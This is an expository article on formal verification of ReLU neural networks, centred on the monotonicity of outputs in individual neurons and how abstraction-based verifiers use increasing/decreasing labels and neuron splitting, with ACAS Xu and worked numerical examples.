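# Monotonicity of Neural Network Outputs in Individual Neurons, and Its Use in Verification

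## Proving a property of a network by bounding its output

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about a network for every input in a given set, for instance that a controller never advises a pilotless aircraft to fly on while another aircraft is straight ahead. Testing cannot prove such a statement, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Much of the work consists of showing that one number computed by the network never exceeds some limit. Raising the value of some neurons can only increase that number, while raising the value of others can only decrease it. Verification tools use this monotonicity to find limits with little computation and to shrink a network before analysing it.

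### Networks and queries

A feedforward network has an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer, and values pass through them in one direction. Each neuron after the input layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant, the bias. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to this sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron is called active when the sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. If Vᵢ is the column of values in layer i, Wᵢ the matrix of weights on the edges into that layer and Bᵢ the column of its biases, then a hidden layer computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), and the output layer computes Vₙ = WₙVₙ₋₁ + Bₙ without ReLU.

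Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The edges out of the input have weights 1 and −1, and the edges into the output have weights 1 and 2, so the network computes

N(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

At x = 3, the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3. At x = −1, they take the values 0 and 1, and the output is 2.

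A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The question is whether some input x₀ satisfies P while N(x₀) satisfies Q. By convention, Q is the negation of the property to be proved. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x₀ is a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, which follows the same convention. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and loses 150 for a wrong one.

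P often describes a box, in which each input ranges over its own interval. For the small network, an example query is whether N(x) > 4 is possible when −1 ≤ x ≤ 3. N(x) equals x when x ≥ 0 and −2x when x < 0, so the output never exceeds 3 on this box and the query is UNSAT.

A verifier is sound if it returns UNSAT only when no counterexample exists and SAT only when one does. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns one of those two answers. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then computes bounds on the output. It returns UNSAT if the bounds suffice to prove the property and "unknown" if they do not, so it is sound but incomplete. SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs and searches from the most promising ones for the extremes of the output. It may return UNSAT if the extremes it finds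 satisfy the property. Because it can miss a more extreme value between the samples, its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

Soundness proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, while most tools compute in floating point. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) monitored their solver's accumulated rounding error and restored its equations when the error grew too large. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for checking counterexamples, but still warn that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details of how the network runs.

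### One output and one threshold

Properties verified in practice often compare several outputs. Elboher and colleagues restrict their method to networks with a single output y and queries of the form y > c, where c is a constant. They convert other queries to this form by adding a few neurons.

Their example is a network with outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ and a query that asks whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃ can occur. They add two neurons and a new output:

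- t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁)
- t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃)
- z = t₁ + t₂

The neuron t₁ is positive exactly when y₂ > y₁, and t₂ is positive exactly when y₂ > y₃. Neither can be negative, so they cannot cancel, and z > 0 exactly when at least one of the comparisons is true. The property that y₂ never exceeds either of the other outputs therefore holds exactly when z never exceeds 0. For example, outputs of 1, 3 and 5 give t₁ = 2, t₂ = 0 and z = 2, which satisfies the query because y₂ > y₁. Outputs of 4, 3 and 5 give z = 0, which does not satisfy it. The old outputs have no activation function, so y₂ − y₁ and y₂ − y₃ are weighted sums of the last hidden layer, and t₁ and t₂ are ordinary ReLU neurons.

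Joining two conditions with "and" requires a slightly larger construction. Both y₂ > y₁ and y₂ > y₃ hold exactly when the smaller of the differences y₂ − y₁ and y₂ − y₃ is positive. That smaller difference equals (y₂ − y₁) − ReLU(y₃ − y₁). The first term must pass through the added ReLU layer without losing its negative values. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives the standard method, which uses two neurons to carry any number s as ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). With one more neuron for ReLU(y₃ − y₁), three added neurons are enough.

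Adversarial robustness, the property that a small disturbance of an input does not change the label a classifier assigns, has the same form. Its violation is an "or" with one term for each rival label. Elboher and colleagues judge the number of added neurons typically negligible compared with the size of the network. Agate, an entrant in the 2026 competition, also combines the network and the specification into one model before it starts to search. After the reduction, proving the property means proving that the maximum of a single output over the permitted inputs is at most c.

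### Why an exact answer is expensive

Once we fix which ReLU neurons are active and which are inactive, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming finds its maximum quickly. But n ReLU neurons have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, and Katz and colleagues observed that a naive encoding makes general-purpose solvers try a great many of them.

They also argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a short certificate can confirm a "yes" answer, and that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every other problem whose "yes" answers have such certificates. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sälzer and Lange found a flaw in each half of the proof and repaired both, so the claim stands. The original argument that the problem lies in NP used a counterexample as the certificate but did not show that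 a short enough one exists. The original hardness argument relied on a group of neurons meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but that group also accepts every value in between.

Their version for a network with one hidden layer and one output shows how logic can hide inside a maximum. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. Every logical variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 and contributes ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½) to the output. That sum reaches its largest value, ½, only at xᵢ = 0 and xᵢ = 1. Every clause subtracts one further ReLU neuron. For "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃" it is

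ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which equals 1 if the inputs are all 0 or 1 and the clause is false, and 0 if the clause is true. With n variables the output can never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. Anyone who could compute the exact maximum of such a network over a box in polynomial time could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

NP-completeness applies to the question of whether a counterexample exists. The opposite question, whether the property holds everywhere, belongs to coNP because a single input is enough to refute the property. No comparably short proof that the property holds is known in general. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that this second question is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of permitted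 inputs that contains an open set. A smaller box therefore does not remove the difficulty in principle. Narrow networks do not remove it either, since *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves coNP-completeness for ReLU networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1.

Froese and colleagues cite an earlier result that the output of a network with an unlimited number of layers is hard even to approximate in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, every fast and sound method of bounding outputs must be loose on some networks. The hardness comes from the ReLU neurons, since Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

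### The ACAS Xu networks

These are worst-case results, and they don't determine how long verification takes on networks that people want to use. The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turning advisories. Its developers worked with a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained 45 networks that replace the table and take up less than 3 MB in total. There is one network for each combination of two coarsely discretized quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory.

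Katz and colleagues describe the networks in detail. Each takes five inputs:

- the distance to the intruding aircraft
- the angle to it
- its heading relative to the system's own aircraft
- the speed of the system's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder

Each also has five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The network's advisory is the one with the lowest score. The networks are fully connected, with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, or 310 neurons counting the inputs and outputs.

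One property they checked is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property already compares one output with one constant. Another is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A violation means that this score is lower than each of the other four, so four comparisons must all hold.

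The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method for linear programs so that it can leave a ReLU neuron undecided and split into the active and inactive cases only when it must. In a test on eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all of them, the commercial linear programming solver Gurobi solved three, and the four general logic solvers solved at most two each. On the threshold property, Reluplex produced a proof for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, or about 2.7 hours each, and required about 1.5 million case splits. That is far fewer splits than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons in a single network, but the running time is slow for a network of this size.

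ACAS Xu was still a scored benchmark in 2026, with 186 instances. Each of its networks has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest image classifier in the same competition has 138 million. Success on ACAS Xu is therefore good evidence that a method works on a realistic controller, but weak evidence that it scales to larger networks.

### Two cheaper routes, and why they need directions

A verifier can compute an upper bound U on the output instead of the exact maximum. If U ≤ c, the property holds, but if U > c, the bound doesn't settle whether it holds. In the small network, with x between −1 and 3, the first hidden neuron lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 3 + 2·1 = 5. This proves that N(x) never exceeds 5 but doesn't prove that it never exceeds 4, even though the true maximum is 3. The bound is loose because the calculation assumes both neurons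 reach their highest values at once, which doesn't happen for any single x.

The other approach keeps the exact verifier but runs it on an easier network. Elboher and colleagues replace N with a smaller network N̄ such that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every permitted x. Any upper bound proved for this over-approximation also holds for N. In the example, N̄(x) can be ReLU(x) + 2, which has one hidden neuron instead of two and is never below N(x) on the box, because ReLU(−x) is at most 1 there. With a threshold of 5, the verifier proves the property. With a threshold of 4, it returns x = 3 as a counterexample, because N̄(3) = 5. This counterexample is spurious, since N(3) = 3. Refining N̄ addresses this by making it more accurate, but also makes it larger.

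Both calculations set the second hidden neuron to its highest value, which was safe only because a higher value there raises the output. Suppose its outgoing weight were −2. Setting the neuron to 1 would then give ReLU(x) − 2, which is 1 at x = 3. The true output there is 3, so this would not be an upper bound, and the safe choice would be the neuron's lowest value, 0. Reluplex applies the same rule to a single weighted sum, computing an upper bound from the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of variables with negative coefficients. In a deeper network, the sign of one weight does not determine which bound is safe, because a positive weight into a neuron that lowers the output has a lowering effect. A neuron may also raise the output along one path and lower it along another, in which case neither of its bounds is safe in general. The same problem affects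 methods that merge several neurons into one. Elboher and colleagues point out that merging an arbitrary pair can produce a smaller network that is no longer an over-approximation.

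## What it means for an output to increase or decrease in a neuron

Whether a verifier may replace a hidden neuron with its highest or lowest value depends on how the output responds when only that neuron in its layer changes. Elboher and colleagues define this response precisely by cutting the network at the neuron's layer. The suffix network from layer i consists of layer i and all later layers, with unchanged weights and biases, and takes the values of layer i as its inputs. If layer i has m neurons, the suffix network is a function f(v₁, …, vₘ) that returns one number. For the small network N(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), the suffix from the hidden layer is f(v₁, v₂) = v₁ + 2v₂.

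### The definition

Suppose two lists of values for the layer, a and b, agree everywhere except at neuron j, where b has the larger value. Neuron j is increasing if f(b) ≥ f(a) for every such pair, and decreasing if f(b) ≤ f(a) for every such pair. Both hidden neurons of the small network are increasing, because their weights in f, 1 and 2, are positive. A neuron that satisfies neither condition has no sign.

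The definition also covers combinations of neuron values that no input can produce. Verifiers need these combinations to compute bounds. For example, the small network's upper bound of 5 is f(3, 1), although no input produces the values 3 and 1 together.

The definition should also cover combinations of neuron values that no input produces. Suppose a layer contains two identical neurons, so that v₁ = v₂ for every input, and let f(v₁, v₂) = −v₁ − v₂. If the definition covered only values that occur, f would count as increasing in both neurons, because no two lists that occur differ in only one place. Yet raising both neurons from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −2. Identical neurons are common in this kind of verification because splitting, which is used to handle neurons without a sign, creates copies that always have equal values.

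### Strict and weak inequalities

Elboher and colleagues use strict inequalities in their definition, so raising the value of an increasing neuron must make the output strictly larger. ReLU networks generally fail this condition. For example, suppose the output is ReLU(v − u), where v and u are neurons in the same layer. If u stays at 1, raising v from 0 to 0.5 leaves the output at 0. This example satisfies Elboher and colleagues' assumption that all biases are zero.

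This failure is widespread. Suppose a neuron before the last hidden layer has only positive outgoing weights. If its value is low enough, every neuron it feeds in the next layer is inactive, and a small further change has no effect on the output. A neuron with only negative outgoing weights has the same problem at high values. The definition covers every pair of input vectors of the suffix network, so taken literally, neither neuron would count as increasing or decreasing. A nonzero outgoing weight guarantees a strict change only in the last hidden layer, where the suffix network is a weighted sum.

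This slip in wording does not affect the method. Elboher and colleagues need their smaller network to satisfy N̄(x) ≥ N(x), and the weak inequality is enough for that. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) also informally describes the labels in terms of an output that "increases", but its argument for merging neurons requires only that the output does not decrease.

Under the weak definition, a neuron that never affects the output is both increasing and decreasing, so a verifier can safely treat it as either.

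### Moving a whole layer at once

The definition concerns one neuron at a time, but verification methods usually change several together. The following lemma connects the two.

Suppose every neuron in a layer has a sign, either increasing or decreasing. If no increasing neuron's value falls and no decreasing neuron's value rises, the output of the suffix network cannot fall, however large the changes are.

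To prove this, let a be the old list of values and b the new one. Change the neurons in order, one at a time. Let zᵏ be the list that takes its first k values from b and the remaining ones from a, so that z⁰ = a and zᵐ = b. The lists zᵏ⁻¹ and zᵏ can differ only at neuron k. If that neuron is increasing, its value has risen or stayed the same, so f(zᵏ) ≥ f(zᵏ⁻¹). If it is decreasing, its value has fallen or stayed the same, and the definition gives the same inequality. Joining the m steps gives

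f(a) = f(z⁰) ≤ f(z¹) ≤ … ≤ f(zᵐ) = f(b).

For an example in numbers, take

f(v₁, v₂, v₃) = 2·ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂ − v₃ − 1).

Here v₁ and v₂ are increasing and v₃ is decreasing. Suppose the values change from (1, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 0).

| Step | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 2) | 2 |
| Raise v₁ to 2 | (2, 1, 2) | 4 |
| Raise v₂ to 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 4 |
| Lower v₃ to 0 | (2, 2, 0) | 5 |

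The second movement has no effect because the ReLU neuron it feeds is still inactive. The proof would not apply to this layer under the strict definition, even though the conclusion is true.

The proof requires the signs to hold at every intermediate list, including lists that no input produces, but only neurons whose values change need a sign. It doesn't use any property of ReLU, and f doesn't have to be differentiable or even continuous.

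If one neuron moves in the unfavourable direction, the lemma no longer applies. In f(v₁, v₂) = v₁ + 2v₂, raising v₁ by 1 and lowering v₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, while raising v₁ by 3 and lowering v₂ by 1 raises it by 1. If every neuron moves in its unfavourable direction, the same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that the output cannot rise.

An example in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters when replacing a network with a smaller one. For positive x, the original network's two hidden neurons have the values v₁ = 10x and v₂ = x, and the output is 3v₁ + 4v₂. The smaller network has a single hidden neuron with the value 10x and the outgoing weight 7, which is equivalent to keeping both neurons and raising v₂ to 10x. At x = 20, this raises v₂ from 20 to 200 and the output from 680 to 1,400. Both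 neurons are increasing, so the lemma guarantees that the new output is never below the old one, but it does not limit how much higher the new output can be.

Some fields start from the joint statement instead. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study systems that change over time, such as traffic networks. They call a function monotone if raising any number of its arguments together, by any amounts, never lowers any component of its result. By the lemma, the suffix network is monotone in this sense if we replace the value of each decreasing neuron by its negative. The one-neuron definition is usually easier to check, but verifiers use the joint version.

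### A neuron without a sign

Consider a neuron v that feeds two neurons in the next layer, which in turn feed the output:

y = ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 1), for v between 0 and 2.

| v | ReLU(v) | 2·ReLU(v − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Up to v = 1, only the first ReLU neuron is active, and the output equals v. Beyond that point, the second one subtracts 2 for each unit increase in v, so the output equals 2 − v. Because the output rises as v goes from 0 to 1 and falls as v goes from 1 to 2, it is neither increasing nor decreasing in v.

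A verifier therefore cannot safely replace v with either end of the interval. Both v = 0 and v = 2 give y = 0, while the true maximum of y is 1. A tool that treated y as increasing in v and set v to 2 would wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 0.

The two paths from v to the output have opposite effects, since raising v raises the output through the first ReLU neuron and lowers it through the second. But opposite effects don't always deprive a neuron of its sign. Let two neurons in the next layer compute the same value, ReLU(v), and let the output give them the weights 2 and −1. Then

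y = 2·ReLU(v) − ReLU(v) = ReLU(v),

and v is increasing, because the first path always outweighs the second. The two ReLU neurons need not be identical for this to happen. In y = 2·ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), the output rises by 2 per unit of v up to v = 1 and by 1 per unit after that.

More generally, take y = p·ReLU(v) − q·ReLU(v − 1) with positive p and q. The slope is p for v between 0 and 1, and p − q above 1, so the neuron is increasing exactly when q ≤ p. The running example has p = 1 and q = 2. Swapping these values makes the neuron increasing without changing the sign of any weight. A rule that uses only the signs of weights along paths, like the one in the next section, can certify that a neuron is increasing or decreasing, but if it certifies neither, the neuron may still be one or the other.

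### Outgoing weights, gradients and input features

Elboher and colleagues also label a neuron pos if all its outgoing weights are positive and neg if all are negative. As Cohen and colleagues explain, these labels describe the neuron's effect on the next layer, while inc and dec, for increasing and decreasing neurons, describe its effect on the output. The two pairs of labels are independent, and all four combinations occur even when a neuron feeds only one ReLU neuron.

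| Outgoing weight of v | Output | y at v = 0 | y at v = 1 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(v) | 0 | 1 | pos, inc |
| 1 | −ReLU(v) | 0 | −1 | pos, dec |
| −1 | −ReLU(1 − v) | −1 | 0 | neg, inc |
| −1 | ReLU(1 − v) | 1 | 0 | neg, dec |

In the last hidden layer, the two kinds of label coincide because the next layer is the output. Earlier in the network, neither label determines the other. In the running example, the neuron v is pos because both of its outgoing weights are 1, but it is neither increasing nor decreasing. Liu and colleagues describe a neuron with an outgoing weight of 4 to a decreasing neuron and −1 to an increasing one. Raising its value raises the decreasing neuron and lowers the increasing one. Both effects can only lower the output, so the neuron is decreasing even though it is neither pos nor neg.

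The lemma uses only the inc and dec labels. Elboher and colleagues' original method merges two neurons only if they have the same inc/dec label and the same pos/neg label, but Liu and colleagues drop pos and neg entirely. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) also describes merging by inc and dec alone.

A sign also differs from a gradient, because it concerns changes of any size from any starting point, whereas a gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes around one point. In the running example, the slope is 1 at v = 0.5 and −1 at v = 1.5. A tool that computed the gradient at a thousand points below 1 would find only positive slopes, which wouldn't prove that v is increasing, though a single negative slope would be enough to prove that it isn't. A slope of zero is compatible with either sign. For example, ReLU(v − 1)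 is increasing but has slope zero at v = 0.5.

Alavi and colleagues state that a differentiable function on a convex set is monotone if and only if none of its partial derivatives is negative anywhere in the set. A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, so verifiers need a version of the derivative condition that allows for them.

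Monotonicity in an input feature is a more familiar property, for instance that a higher income never lowers a credit score. It is the same definition applied to the input layer, with the whole network as the suffix. It does not follow from the signs of the hidden neurons. In N(x) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), the output is increasing in both hidden neurons, yet it falls from 2 to 0 as x goes from −1 to 0 and then rises to 3 as x goes to 3. Raising x raises one hidden neuron and lowers the other, so the lemma does not apply.

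A network's output can be increasing in an input but decreasing in a hidden neuron. For example, N(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is increasing in x but decreasing in its second hidden neuron, which has an outgoing weight of −1. A verifier therefore can't infer which bound to use for a particular hidden neuron from a guarantee that the output is monotonic in an input.

### Signs that hold only on a region

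A verification query restricts the inputs, which often restricts the hidden neurons to narrow ranges. In the running example, the output is increasing in v if v stays between 0 and 1, and decreasing in v if v stays between 1 and 2. Bounds on derivatives can establish the direction over such a range when the signs of the weights do not.

The lemma still applies on a region if the region contains the old list, the new list and all the lists between them. A box that contains the old and new lists also contains the intermediate ones, because each intermediate list takes every coordinate from one of those two. The replacement value must also stay inside the region. Suppose a tool establishes that v is increasing between 0 and 1, but then replaces it by a looser upper bound of 2. The output becomes 0, although the original network reaches 1. The result is wrong even though 2 is a valid upper bound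 for a neuron that never exceeds 1. If v were increasing everywhere, the looser bound would only make the result less precise.

### The sign depends on the output

A neuron's sign, increasing or decreasing, is defined only for a particular output. Suppose a classifier has scores y₁ = 5 + v and y₂ = 3v, and we want to prove that the first class always wins when the neuron v is between 1 and 3. Both scores increase in v, but the margin y₁ − y₂ = 5 − 2v decreases. As v goes from 1 to 3, the first score rises from 6 to 8 while the margin falls from 3 to −1, so the second class wins at v = 3. A verifier that used the sign for y₁ would look for the smallest margin at v = 1 instead of v = 3.

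The extra neurons that turn a property with several comparisons into one output can even remove a sign. Take the scores y₁ = 2v, y₂ = v + 1 and y₃ = 2, and ask whether y₂ can exceed either of the others. The combined output is

z = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) = ReLU(1 − v) + ReLU(v − 1).

Raising v never lowers any of the three scores. It always lowers y₂ − y₁ and raises y₂ − y₃, so v also has a sign for each comparison. But z is 1 at v = 0, 0 at v = 1 and 1 again at v = 2, so v has no sign for z, the output that the verifier has to bound. Tools must therefore build the combined output before determining the signs.

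If a neuron v is increasing for the output y, it is decreasing for −y, and vice versa. A verifier that needs a lower bound on y can look for an upper bound on −y, with the labels "increasing" and "decreasing" swapped for every neuron.

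## Reading a neuron's sign from the weights, and splitting neurons that have none

The definition of a sign compares outputs over infinitely many pairs of lists, so a tool cannot check it case by case. For some neurons, the signs of the weights determine the neuron's sign, and a tool can find these neurons in one backward pass through the network. For the rest, a tool can rewrite the network so that every hidden neuron has a sign, without changing the network's output for any input.

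### Labelling backwards from the output

The pass starts at the single output y, which is labeled increasing because raising y raises the output by the same amount. It then moves back one layer at a time, so when it reaches a layer, the neurons in the layer after it already have their labels.

- A neuron is increasing if its positive outgoing weights all lead to increasing neurons and its negative ones all lead to decreasing neurons.
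- A neuron is decreasing if its positive outgoing weights all lead to decreasing neurons and its negative ones all lead to increasing neurons.

Edges of weight zero do not count. A neuron that meets neither condition stays unlabelled, and so does any earlier neuron with a nonzero weight into it.

The two conditions are shorter if we write s = 1 for an increasing neuron and s = −1 for a decreasing one. A neuron is increasing if w·s is positive on every outgoing edge of nonzero weight, where w is the edge's weight and s is the value for the neuron it leads to. The neuron is decreasing if w·s is negative on every such edge.

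Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, p with outgoing weight 3 and q with outgoing weight −2. Then p is increasing and q is decreasing. Three neurons in the layer before them get the following labels.

| Neuron | Weight to p (s = 1) | Weight to q (s = −1) | Values of w·s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −4 | 1 and 4 | increasing |
| b | −1 | 2 | −1 and −2 | decreasing |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 and −1 | none |

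The proof that these labels are correct is by induction backward from the output. Suppose the labels in the next layer are correct, and a neuron that meets the condition for "increasing" rises while the rest of its layer stays fixed. In the next layer, the weighted sum rises for every neuron it connects to by a positive weight, falls for every neuron it connects to by a negative weight, and stays the same for the others. ReLU is nondecreasing, so no increasing neuron in the next layer falls and no decreasing one rises. The unlabelled neurons don't change, because the weights from the raised neuron to them are zero. By the lemma on moving a whole layer, the output does not fall. The same argument works for a decreasing neuron with the inequalities reversed.

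This doesn't depend on the biases, and it requires only that ReLU never decreases. Liu and colleagues say their method could therefore handle sigmoid and tanh, smooth activation functions that always increase, although they tested it only on ReLU networks.

### The sign of a path

The same labels follow from a rule about paths. A path runs from a neuron to the output along edges of nonzero weight, and its sign is the sign of the product of those weights. A neuron with no path cannot affect the output, so a tool can delete it beforehand. The backward pass labels each remaining neuron increasing if all its paths are positive and decreasing if all its paths are negative. It leaves the neuron unlabelled if it has paths of both signs.

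This holds because every path consists of an edge of some weight w into a neuron k of the next layer, followed by a path from k. If k is increasing, all the continuations from k are positive, so the path has the sign of w. If k is decreasing, they are all negative, so the path has the opposite sign. Either way, the path has the sign of w·s. If k is unlabelled, it has continuations of both signs, so the earlier neuron has paths of both signs too. In the table, the paths from neuron a have products 1·3 = 3 and (−4)·(−2) = 8, while those from neuron c have products 3 and −2.

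Listing every path is impractical in a real network. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so a neuron in the first layer has 50⁵, or about 312 million, paths to a single output. The backward pass gets the same answer by using each of the 12,550 weights between that layer and the output once.

*Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)* treats this kind of labelling as a problem about signed graphs, in which every edge is positive or negative. The task is to give each node a value of 1 or −1 so that positive edges join equal values and negative edges join opposite ones. This is possible if and only if every loop, ignoring edge direction, contains an even number of negative edges. The backward pass therefore succeeds everywhere exactly when the graph of hidden and output neurons meets this condition. Neuron c breaks it, because its edges to p and q and their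 edges to the output form a loop with one negative weight. A connected graph has at most two consistent assignments, and each is the reverse of the other. In a neural network, one gives the signs for y and the other gives the signs for −y.

The path rule is sufficient for a sign but not necessary. A neuron with paths of both signs can still be increasing, like v in y = 2·ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). No rule that uses only the signs of the weights could label that neuron, because it would have to give the same label to v in the running example, which has the same pattern of signs. A missing label doesn't affect soundness, but a tool may split a neuron that already had a sign.

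### Sharing out the outgoing weights

Splitting replaces a neuron v with copies that have the same incoming weights and bias as v. Each outgoing edge of v goes to exactly one copy, and the other copies get weight zero for that edge.

Splitting v in this way never changes the function that the network computes. Every copy applies ReLU to the same sum as v did, so every copy has the value of v. A neuron in the next layer that received w·v from the original now receives w·v from one copy and zero from the others. Its weighted sum is therefore the same as before, and so is the network's output. This holds for every input, however often a tool repeats the step. The tool must still divide the outgoing edges among the copies so that each copy passes the labelling test.

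Elboher and colleagues first split every hidden neuron into a pos copy, which keeps the positive outgoing weights, and a neg copy, which keeps the negative ones. They then go backwards through the layers and split each copy again according to whether its edges lead to increasing or decreasing neurons, so one neuron can become four.

| Outgoing edges | To increasing neurons | To decreasing neurons |
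|---|---|---|
| Positive weights | pos, increasing | pos, decreasing |
| Negative weights | neg, decreasing | neg, increasing |

Splitting neurons into pos and neg copies has a precedent in theoretical neuroscience, where Dale's principle holds that a nerve cell either excites all the cells it acts on or inhibits all of them. *Dale's Principle is necessary for an optimal neuronal network's dynamics* (2013) includes a proof that gives a cell with mixed effects a structurally identical twin and moves the negative connections to the twin.

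Liu and colleagues use a single backward pass and at most two copies, v⁺ and v⁻. For an edge of weight w into a neuron k with sign s(k), they set

- the weight from v⁺ to w if w·s(k) > 0, and to 0 otherwise
- the weight from v⁻ to w if w·s(k) < 0, and to 0 otherwise

All the edges of v⁺ then have a positive w·s, so v⁺ is increasing, and by the same reasoning v⁻ is decreasing.

A tool can turn the four-copy network into the two-copy network by merging the two increasing copies in the table into v⁺ and the two decreasing copies into v⁻. Each merged neuron keeps the same incoming weights and takes the outgoing edges of both its copies, one pos and one neg. Since all four copies have equal values, the next layer receives exactly what it did before.

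Liu and colleagues illustrate their version with a neuron that has a bias of −1 and three outgoing edges: one of weight 2 to an increasing neuron, one of weight 4 to a decreasing neuron, and one of weight −1 to another increasing neuron. The products w·s are 2, −4 and −1, so v⁺ keeps the first edge and v⁻ keeps the other two. Suppose the inputs to the neuron add up to 4 before the bias is added. The original neuron then has the value 3 and sends 6, 12 and −3 to the next layer. After the split, v⁺ and v⁻ both have the value 3, so v⁺ sends 6 and v⁻ sends 12 and −3.

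The method of Elboher and colleagues would split the same neuron into three. A pos, increasing copy takes the weight 2, a pos, decreasing copy takes the weight 4, and a neg, decreasing copy takes the weight −1. The fourth copy, neg and increasing, would have no edges, because no negative weight leads to a decreasing neuron. Their own illustration includes a neuron of this kind, and they note that four copies are only the worst case.

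Elboher and colleagues state in a lemma that any network has an equivalent one in which every hidden neuron is pos or neg and also increasing or decreasing, with at most four times as many neurons. The corresponding lemma by Liu and colleagues lowers the limit to twice as many, because it drops the pos and neg labels and requires only that every hidden neuron be increasing or decreasing. For the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network, the limits are 1,200 and 600. Liu and colleagues name the quadrupling as one of the main reasons the earlier tool produced such large networks in their tests.

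### Splitting the running example

In y = ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 1), the neuron v feeds two ReLU neurons through weights of 1. ReLU(v) has the outgoing weight 1 and is increasing, while ReLU(v − 1) has the outgoing weight −2 and is decreasing. So v⁺ takes the edge to the first of them, v⁻ takes the edge to the second, and the suffix network becomes a function of two values:

g(v⁺, v⁻) = ReLU(v⁺) − 2·ReLU(v⁻ − 1).

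The split assigns the rising effect of v to v⁺ and its falling effect to v⁻, so raising v⁺ never lowers g, and raising v⁻ never raises it. When both copies equal v, g(v, v) = y, which is 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at v = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, as before. The output still rises and then falls as the input changes, because the input moves both copies together.

### How far splitting spreads

A neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing edge, to the output, so it always has a sign. In earlier layers, splitting one neuron can force another to split. Suppose a neuron u feeds v in the running example through a weight of 3. Both copies of v keep all incoming edges, so after the split u has an edge of weight 3 to v⁺ and another to v⁻. Raising u now raises both an increasing neuron and a decreasing one, so u fails the labelling test and has to split as well. The same happens with any nonzero weight.

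In a fully connected network without zero weights, splitting one neuron therefore requires splitting every hidden neuron in all earlier layers. A first split is very hard to avoid. Suppose the last hidden layer has 50 neurons. A neuron in the layer before it can stay unsplit only if the signs of its 50 outgoing weights all agree with the labels of the neurons they lead to, or all disagree with them. If each sign were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, this would happen with probability 2/2⁵⁰, or about once in 560 trillion. The signs in a trained network are not random in this way, but without some special structure there is no reason to expect such a match. Networks with many zero weights may need fewer copies, and training can also force the signs to match.

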